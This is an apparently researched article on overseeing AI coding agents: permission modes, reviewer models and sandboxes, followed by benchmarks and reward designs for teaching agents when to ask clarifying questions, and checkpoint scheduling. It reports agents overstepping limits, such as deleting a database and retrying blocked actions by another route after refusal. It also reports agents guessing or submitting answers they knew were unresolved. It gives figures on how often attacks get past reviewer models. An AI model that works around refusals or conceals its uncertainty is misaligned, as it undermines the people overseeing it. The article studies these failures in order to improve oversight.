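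Codex also has a Full Access mode, which corresponds roughly to bypass mode. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks against an OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time in Full Access and 5.8% of the time with automatic review. The reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, a large difference that the Claude results did not show. Anthropic paid for the test and notes that OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before the results were published, so the figures may no longer hold.

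Sandboxes and reviewers can also work together. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command has no network access unless the agent lists the addresses it needs. The reviewing model judges whether the command and its list are reasonable. If it approves them, the sandbox opens only those addresses, and only for that command.

A fixed allowlist is simpler still. Claude Code has a mode for automated jobs that allows only what the user approved beforehand and refuses everything else without waiting for an answer. This works well when someone can predict what the job will need, and badly when the agent has to improvise.

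Fixed rules also can't express everything people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote in plain language in their projects' instruction files. An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, and human labels suggested the true share was lower. A rule like "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, but permission rules match only things like the command or the file's location.

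### Amazon's case for narrow permissions

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued for fixed limits in an interview with The Register. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because approval fatigue sets in quickly.

Amazon instead uses three layers. Fixed prohibitions rule out destructive actions for every agent. Each agent also has a maximum set of permissions. Within that maximum, the system generates a narrower policy for each task, based on what the user wants done. The last layer requires judging intent, so the consent problem remains. But a mistake there can't take the agent beyond its maximum, whereas a mistake by auto mode's reviewer could allow any action within the user's own permissions.

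Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on a particular person's behalf. The person who deployed it remains responsible. Brandwine says the purpose is to make people think about how they deploy agents, not to frighten them out of it.

Brandwine also described what happens after a refusal. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete it and create a new one, even with no attacker involved. If the system tells the agent only that it lacks permission, the agent tries to do the same thing another way. Telling it why, for example that the deletion would disrupt a live service, worked much better. In most auto mode sessions, the agent receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "data exfiltration". That gives it some explanation, but if Brandwine is right, a full sentence might lead to fewer repeat attempts. He gave no figures, so this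 would be worth testing.

Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that language models are probabilistic, so the same safeguard may work one time and fail the next. Organisations should therefore put the main limits outside the model, where no input can change them. It recommends asking people to decide only about actions with serious consequences. Organisations should record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and use the record to relax approval for one kind of operation at a time. They should tighten approval again if the results get worse, and keep some limits permanently.

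Amazon sells tools for enforcing such limits, so it has a commercial reason to recommend them. Narrow permissions also stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that predict which permissions a task will need. They left 11% and 21% of tasks without at least one required permission, and those tasks would fail if the system enforced the predictions strictly. These figures aren't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, which is measured per action rather than per task, but they may help explain why employees keep asking for broader access.

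Fixed limits may not satisfy regulators either. Clubic, a French technology site, points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and makes no exception for fast or repetitive work.

### Is a check that sometimes misses good enough?

Willison notes that, by Anthropic's own figures, auto mode would let through 11% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without the data or tools that could do harm. His objection is strongest for losses that a company can't absorb.

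Anthropic replies that the check should be compared with the manual prompt it replaces. People missed 86.4% of the same commands, so a manual prompt is also a probabilistic check, and a much worse one. Even AWS, which wants fixed limits first, treats human approval as a secondary control in *Balancing speed and safety* because reviewers can miss things.

The reply seems right for someone choosing between auto mode and habitual clicking. It could still fail if auto mode led people to use agents far more, since more actions mean more chances for harm. With miss rates of 86.4% for habitual clicking and 11% for auto mode, agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many harmful actions for the same number to get through. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, a much smaller increase. The margin would be smaller for vague requests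 if the 81% miss rate holds there, although people would presumably do badly on those too.

The reply is a weak answer to Willison's proposal, because he isn't defending manual prompts. Limiting what the agent's credentials could reach would have saved PocketOS's database without a person or model having to catch the deletion. The reviewing model is most useful for actions that such limits can't rule out, because the agent needs them for its work but shouldn't take them in every circumstance.

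*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes some companies that already divide the work this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to auto mode. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto uses auto mode for most things but switches it off when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. These are satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose to feature, but all of them keep some actions out of the automated check.

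## How an agent recognises that it needs to ask a question

An agent may need to ask a person because an action is risky or because the instruction leaves open something only the person knows. Permission rules and reviewing models try to detect risky actions, but an agent can misinterpret an instruction without doing anything dangerous. Suppose a manager asks an agent how many quick pit stops a racing team made last season. If the agent counts stops under three seconds and the manager meant under two and a half, the manager gets a plausible but wrong number. Every command the agent runs is a harmless database query, so there is nothing for a reviewing model to block.

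Sometimes both reasons apply, as with the agent that couldn't tell whether "old branches" included the shared ones. Warning an agent about the danger doesn't give it the missing fact, so it can know that a deletion is permanent and still be confident that it has the right server. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, that gave three coding agents 2,208 infrastructure requests with something left unspecified. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs broke at least one of the limits set for the test. Warnings about an action's consequences didn't significantly reduce the agents' tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear.

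### A benchmark with planted gaps

Most tests of coding agents specify the task completely, so they can't show whether an agent asks when it should. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores the same as one that would have checked. In April 2026 the data company Scale AI released a test designed to make guessing fail, described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026).

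Researchers took 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half involve changing real software projects, and half involve writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Leading models could usually solve each task. Human experts then removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each one, creating 1,131 gaps in total. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", for which different people would list different countries. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California.

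Each gap had to be realistic and have one definite answer that the agent could neither find nor guess. The researchers rejected gaps that a common default would fill, such as three retries after a failed connection. On every task, models that couldn't ask anyone had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the information. So a model that fails a task probably failed to ask, although some of the software tasks were hard in themselves.

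Most of the gaps appear only once the agent has started work, so an agent that asks all its questions before looking at anything would miss most of them. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access.

The agents put their questions to a simulated person, played by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". Compared with human labels, it recognised 91% of valid questions. It also rejects broad questions, and if a question covers two gaps, it answers only one. A human colleague would probably give a useful reply to a vague question, so the test is harsher than real life on agents that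 ask vague questions.

### How Ask-F1 scores the questions

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

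Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%, but its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all be 80%.

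Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match what a user wants. An agent that asks one good question about the same task and guesses the other four answers has 100% precision and 20% recall. Its Ask-F1 is 33%, more than twice that of the agent that asked 50 questions and resolved four gaps. At half a minute each, those 50 questions would take 25 minutes of someone's time. Whether that is worse than three extra guesses depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure.

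### What the models did

The table gives the results for the four models in the main experiment. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
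| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

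Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the SQL tasks, but its pass rate still fell from 90.7% to 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing information. On the software tasks, no model's pass rate exceeded 10%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in software tasks with common patterns because they have learned so much about ordinary software practice, whereas a business term in a database is easier to recognise as undefined. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents' instructions told them that a knowledgeable person was available and to ask about anything they couldn't resolve themselves.

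The pass rates make the models look worse at noticing gaps than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An SQL task has four gaps on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts and succeed at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the actual 39.3%. If it resolved 90% of gaps, the same calculation would give 96%, so a moderate improvement in noticing gaps could raise the pass rate a great deal.

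Trinh and colleagues also used a model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 was supposed to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, many of them too broad to get an answer.

Claude's failures are harder to interpret. Scale's blog post about *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) highlights that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes things up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In the paper's breakdown, this was 9 of 20 runs, all on SQL tasks, in a condition where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it did the same in 8 of 20. Those 8 runs are still failures to ask at the obvious moment, but 20 runs are too few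 to say much about a model's character.

Later results suggest that these habits can change quickly. In the paper's full leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. On software tasks the pass rate rose from 1% to 32%, and the share of gaps resolved rose from 27% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% overall, but Scale Labs gives that score a margin of about five points, so it can't be ranked against GPT-5.5. Trinh and colleagues argue that each family of models fails in its own stable way, but GPT-5.5 no longer fits their description of GPT models as rarely asking. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so these scores are a poor guide to how often the latest agents ask.

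### Asking only when something is missing

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent asks needless questions when its instructions are complete. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both situations with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing value or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

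Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks where they shouldn't. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

Some of the pairs test risk, but two of the eight categories cover the same kind of gap as HiL-Bench. The best score was 69.4% when a required value was missing and 53.3% when the request could mean more than one action. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so these scores could easily be off by fifteen points. A refusal also earns the same credit as a question, although only a question helps the user get the task done.

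The models were no more careful when acting would alter data or send something. They refused in 63.0% of those tasks and in 62.0% of the tasks that asked only for a report. Models also failed by noticing the problem late. Seven cancelled a customer's flight before spotting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In the categories where the problem emerges during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output.

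### Recognising ambiguity without asking

If a model sees the evidence and carries on, it may have failed to understand it, or it may have understood it and not acted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these two cases with 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which were ambiguous, such as who played Annie (there have been several films). They asked ten models to answer the questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous. Most models labelled 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but when answering, they asked for clarification on at most 5% of them. GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions and asked for clarification on 0.3%.

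Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask even less often. Su and Cardie think the models treat supporting text as a sign that the question has an answer, even when the passages don't settle which answer the person wants. Access to many files may affect a coding agent in a similar way, though Su and Cardie tested only trivia questions.

However, the models were worse at recognising ambiguity than these results suggest. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4o called 62% of them ambiguous. A model that often answers "ambiguous" when asked will catch many ambiguous questions even if it is bad at telling them apart from clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones. These models are also old, and guessing which Annie someone means does little harm.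 Still, the gap between 75.5% and 0.3% is too large for loose labelling to explain, so GPT-4.1 detected some of the ambiguity without this affecting what it did.

Su and Cardie blame training. Developers reward models for answers that people rate as helpful, so a model learns not to mention its doubts if doing so lowers its reward. Trinh and colleagues add that benchmarks give developers the same incentive, because they supply complete instructions and reward agents that finish without help. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that even training data about questions mostly rewards how fluent a question is, not how much it finds out, so models learn to ask safe, generic ones. None of these papers tests the explanation on the training of a commercial model, but it is plausible and fits how much behaviour changes when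 researchers directly reward asking.

Developers also give their models written guidance on when to ask. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It warns that stopping to wait for a person on a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as posing a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that are visible and easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This is good advice about risk, but it helps less with stops where the agent never reaches a destructive action.

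The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, had a fairly mechanical rule. Under that 2024 version, models were to ask when a request was significantly unclear and a person was there to answer, and otherwise not to ask by default. The October 2026 version starts from faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, so it is relying more on training to teach them when to ask.

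### Rewarding good questions

Reinforcement learning has a model try a task many times and adjusts it towards the behaviour that earns more reward. Trinh and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward based on the two parts of Ask-F1. The model earned 0.3 for each question aimed at a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned the share of gaps it had found, up to 1.

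This reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, while a question that misses loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. A developer who cared more about people's attention could raise the penalty for a miss to 0.55, for example, and the chance would then have to be above 50%.

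In Scale's copy of *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, Ask-F1 on SQL tasks rose from 18% to 46% after training, and the pass rate rose from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the pass rate from 1% to 7%. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other kind, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting what it can't resolve. That may be right, but all the tasks came from the same benchmark, so the model could instead have learned that every task hides several gaps and that asking helps. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, so the rise from 1% to 7% is about two tasks.

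Rewarding an agent for asking about planted gaps requires someone to plant and list them. Deng and colleagues instead reward a question by how much its answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. The reward is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the user's true goal after the exchange, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned before.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel "my order" and has two orders. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If it asks which one, and the answer raises the probability of the right order to 95%, the reward is ln(0.95) − ln(0.5), or about 0.64. If the model had already been 90% sure, the same question would earn only about 0.05. A vague question such as "can you tell me more?" earns nothing if the reply adds nothing. (The actual calculation averages over the words in a written description of the goal.)

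Deng and colleagues trained a small model to work alongside a customer-service agent and ask questions when the agent's actions revealed a gap. Without it, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. With an untrained version, which stepped in 4.2 times per task, the agent completed 14.9%. With the trained version, which stepped in 1.3 times per task, it completed 17.8%. The agent did worse with a version trained on another model's ratings of question quality than with no questioner. Across five different agents, the trained questioner raised success by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task on average. The gains are small and the agents were weak, but these results suggest that asking fewer, better questions can help more than asking many.

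In this method, the model in training also estimates the probabilities, so the measure shifts as the model changes. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid that with a frozen copy that never changes. Their method, CIGAsk, takes the user's reply out of the conversation and checks how much less likely the frozen copy then considers the correct answer. This rewards good questions but doesn't teach the model when to ask, so Li and colleagues add a second reward based on whether the request really was ambiguous:

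| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Because staying quiet on a clear request earns zero, a model going by this reward alone does better to ask whenever it puts the chance of ambiguity above one in three. If staying quiet on a clear request also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one in two. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a reward that favours asking.

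Tests of the CIGAsk training method used questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's operating loss, with no year given, when the table covers two years. A model that had only learned from example conversations containing clarifying questions never asked one itself. A model told to decide for itself whether to ask did so on 32.9% of the ambiguous requests and 41.0% of the clear ones, so it could not usefully tell them apart. After CIGAsk training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones, and gave much better answers.

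That is a large improvement, but about six in ten of the trained model's questions would still be unnecessary. Li and colleagues report that 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent is unsure because the task is hard, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the request is vague, in which case it should ask. Most users can't retrain the model behind their agent, but they can instruct it to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report at each step both their confidence in the next action and how underspecified the request was, from 0 (fully specified)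 to 1 (critical details missing). Agents had to ask when the second number was 0.5 or above.

He tested this on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, with details removed from half of them. For example, "a black leather bag" might become "a bag". Averaged over five models, the agents' F1 score for asking at the right times on the household tasks was 73% higher than that of agents reporting one number. The results varied a lot between models and tasks. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 almost never asked needlessly and caught about half of the incomplete requests. On the shopping tasks, it caught about one in ten, and only 27% of its questions were about incomplete requests, worse than asking at random. Presumably it treats a request that doesn't give a bag's colour as complete because it can find plenty of bags.

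Reporting the extra number may also distract the agent. Average success fell from 28.6% with one number to 27.0% with two, which could be chance, but on a set of realistic web tasks it fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev examined the failures and found that agents devoted much of their reasoning to whether the request was clear and little to the task. GPT-5.1's reported confidence in its actions was also higher than its success rate on every benchmark, so the numbers that models give about themselves may be unreliable.

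An agent can also be right that something is missing and still ask about the wrong thing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, in which a person knew facts that were missing from the request. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others, worded similarly, made no difference. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were poorly targeted. With information missing, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts.

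Rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty doesn't fully solve the problem of when to ask. An answer can teach the agent a lot about what the user wants without changing what it does, in which case the question only wastes the user's time. The ask-or-act rule counts the loss from acting on a wrong guess, which is zero if the right guess would have led to the same action.

### What simulated people leave out

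Nearly all of these results depend on simulated people who answer unusually well. In HiL-Bench, a good question gets the exact missing fact. The simulated user in CIGAsk knows what the real request was, and Matsnev's agents received the complete original request as soon as they asked about an incomplete one. Deng and colleagues made their simulated user strict because a helpful one would reveal the goal even when asked a vague question, and the model would learn to ask vague questions.

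Zhou recorded 79 sessions with 19 people and compared their replies with a simulated user's. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. People may do better with a direct question than with a bad plan. But if they left out facts just as often when answering direct questions, an agent that asked the right question about each of four gaps would get all four facts at the first attempt only about 11% of the time.

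Simulated people also don't get bored or irritated, so an agent's tenth question gets as good an answer as its first, and they always know what they want. HiL-Bench includes only gaps with one definite answer, but a real manager may not know what counts as a quick pit stop until she sees the times. Zhou used the recorded sessions to build a simulated user that replies more like the participants did. This should make later tests more realistic, though it is based on only 19 people.

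## When to ask: checkpoints, queues and interruptions

An agent that knows it needs a person's input still has to decide when to ask. It may build an hour of work on a wrong guess if it asks too late, but if it stops too often, the person might as well do the task themselves.

### Where to stop in one long task

The ask-or-act rule covers single actions. Zhou and colleagues worked out how to place checkpoints along a whole task. To see how people deal with agents' mistakes, they first watched eight participants use commercial agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, participants reviewed the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. One of the agents let them take control while it worked, but six said they still didn't know when to look.

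Most participants handled mistakes through a cycle that Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the final screen with what they had asked for. If the two didn't match, they went back to the beginning, read the agent's steps until they found the first bad one, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. The agent's list of steps could mislead them. In the travel task, the list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

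Frequent checkpoints add confirmations. Infrequent ones leave more steps to search through after a mistake and more work to redo. To find the best balance, the model calculates the expected time for every possible gap between checks. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = C + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × D + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

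where the sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm the result at a checkpoint, D the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. S is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. V(j) is the expected time still to come once the person has verified step j, if all later checks are in the best places.

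The person always spends C. If there are no mistakes, they continue from step j. If the first mistake is at step m, they inspect the steps up to m, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the task resumes with everything before m verified. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule, and the time to explain each correction, which the person needs no matter when they find the mistake.

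Since V appears on both sides of the equation, the calculation starts at the end of the task, where a check always happens, and works backwards. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and set C, D and R to 1.

If the person has verified step 4, only step 5 is left. They spend 1 unit confirming it. If it's wrong, which has a 15% chance, they spend 1 unit inspecting it, the agent spends 1 unit redoing it, and the process repeats. The expected time x therefore satisfies x = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + x), which gives 1.53.

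Once a person has verified step 3, a single check after step 5 takes less time on average than checks after both steps 4 and 5. With the single check, there is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong, which takes 1 unit of time to inspect and 2 to redo. There is a 12.75% chance that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong, which takes 2 units to inspect and 1 to redo. The expected time is 2.39 units, compared with 3.06 for two checks. The additional check adds a confirmation in the 85% of cases where step 4 is right, and saves one unit of inspecting or redoing in the 28% of cases where something is wrong.

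Continuing back to the start gives the whole schedule:

| Last verified step | Best place for the next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

If nothing goes wrong, the person checks after steps 2 and 5. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units on average, and checking only at the end would take 9.68.

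### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and they set the accuracy per step at 87.5%, 91% and 93%, so each task had about a one-in-three chance of being completed without a mistake. Every participant did two matched trials of each task, one with the model's checkpoints and one with a single review at the end.

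Intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or 13.5%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because people had stopped to confirm correct work and had little to redo with or without the checks. Each confirmation was also 38% shorter with the checks, since people had fewer steps to think about.

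Most of the trials contained a planted mistake, and the timing comparison seems to include only those. With the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have no mistake, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. But if every step is equally reliable, the first mistake is more likely to come early, when checks help most, than late. The participants also had good reason to look carefully, unlike someone whose agent is nearly always right.

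The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a review at the end, so we can't tell from it whether the exact placement matters. In a separate simulation without participants, Zhou and colleagues tried checkpoints at random steps. Tasks took longer with too few or too many checkpoints, but with the right number, random placement did almost as well as the model's. Spacing a sensible number of checks evenly would probably work nearly as well too, at least when the steps are about equally reliable. The exact placement should matter more when one part of a task is especially error-prone, and in another simulation the model put more checks there.

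The model also assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly. In the earlier study with eight participants, people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of the 40 trials. Three of those were in Overcooked, where they noticed something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

The model measures only time, and it counts the time the agent spends redoing its work as time the person spends waiting. Someone who does other work meanwhile loses less time to a redo and more to each check, so they should check less often than the model implies. In the model, the agent can also fix every mistake by redoing its work, but that doesn't undo a deleted shared branch or a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

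### Spacing checks as agents improve

Zhou and colleagues cite benchmark scores of 30% to 60% from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, but newer agents make fewer mistakes. In a 16-step simulation, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and only one check, at the end, when accuracy was 99%.

Longer tasks still need intermediate checks. A rough version of the model gives the spacing. If checks are n steps apart and a step goes wrong with a small probability 1 − p, a mistake falls in the gap with a probability of about n(1 − p). On average it comes halfway through, so it leads to about n/2 steps of inspecting and n/2 of redoing. The expected time per step is lowest when

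n ≈ √(2C ÷ ((1 − p) × (D + R)))

The simulation of image editing used 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. With those times, the best gap between checks is about 4 steps at 91% accuracy, 12 at 99% and 39 at 99.9%. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth only cuts checks to about a third. If the agent's tasks also become ten times longer, the person makes more checks per task than before.

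A system can estimate p as it works. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark and updating the estimate after each success or failure. If the benchmark counts as 9 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate starts at 90%, and 10 more correct steps raise it to 95%. The checks become less frequent as the agent gets more steps right, much as one participant said they would treat a new employee. But this only works if the person reviews each step. If they approve ten steps without reading them, the estimate still rises, and the system asks less often when it should ask more.

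### How long an answer stays useful

A clarifying question can prevent a mistake that a checkpoint would find only afterwards, provided the answer comes before the agent has built much on its guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave agents tasks with information missing, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally takes. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment tested the timing of an answer separately from the agents' ability to notice that they needed one.

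The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The missing information was either the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use).

| Task and missing information | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
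| Short tool-use tasks, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Coding tasks, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Coding tasks, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark usually came after a single action. An agent that is unsure what to produce should therefore ask almost immediately, when the person who typed the request is also most likely to still be at the screen.

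The paper's abstract goes further and states that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The figures support this only for the tool-use tasks with missing inputs, where agents succeeded 25% of the time if they got the answer 90% of the way through and 33% if they never got it. On the coding tasks, even the latest answers were much better than none, probably because an agent can usually rewrite code it has already written. Each row rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of a task and a model, so gaps of ten points could easily be chance. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little visible difference.

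When the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions on those office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three. Asking everything at the start isn't enough, though, because many gaps emerge only during the work.

### Several agents sharing one person

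A person who runs several agents may have several questions waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's Codex in which two agents have stopped to wait for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

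An agent could answer some of these questions by searching old records or project files. Wang and colleagues therefore model an agent that, in each short period, can search for the missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on, then withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The person is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, notifications and answers, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

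Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records (p = 0.6), and that a search finds it half the time if it's there (α = 0.5). The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the fact is less likely to be there at all, so the chance for the next search falls to 21%, and then to 14%. After k failures, it is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

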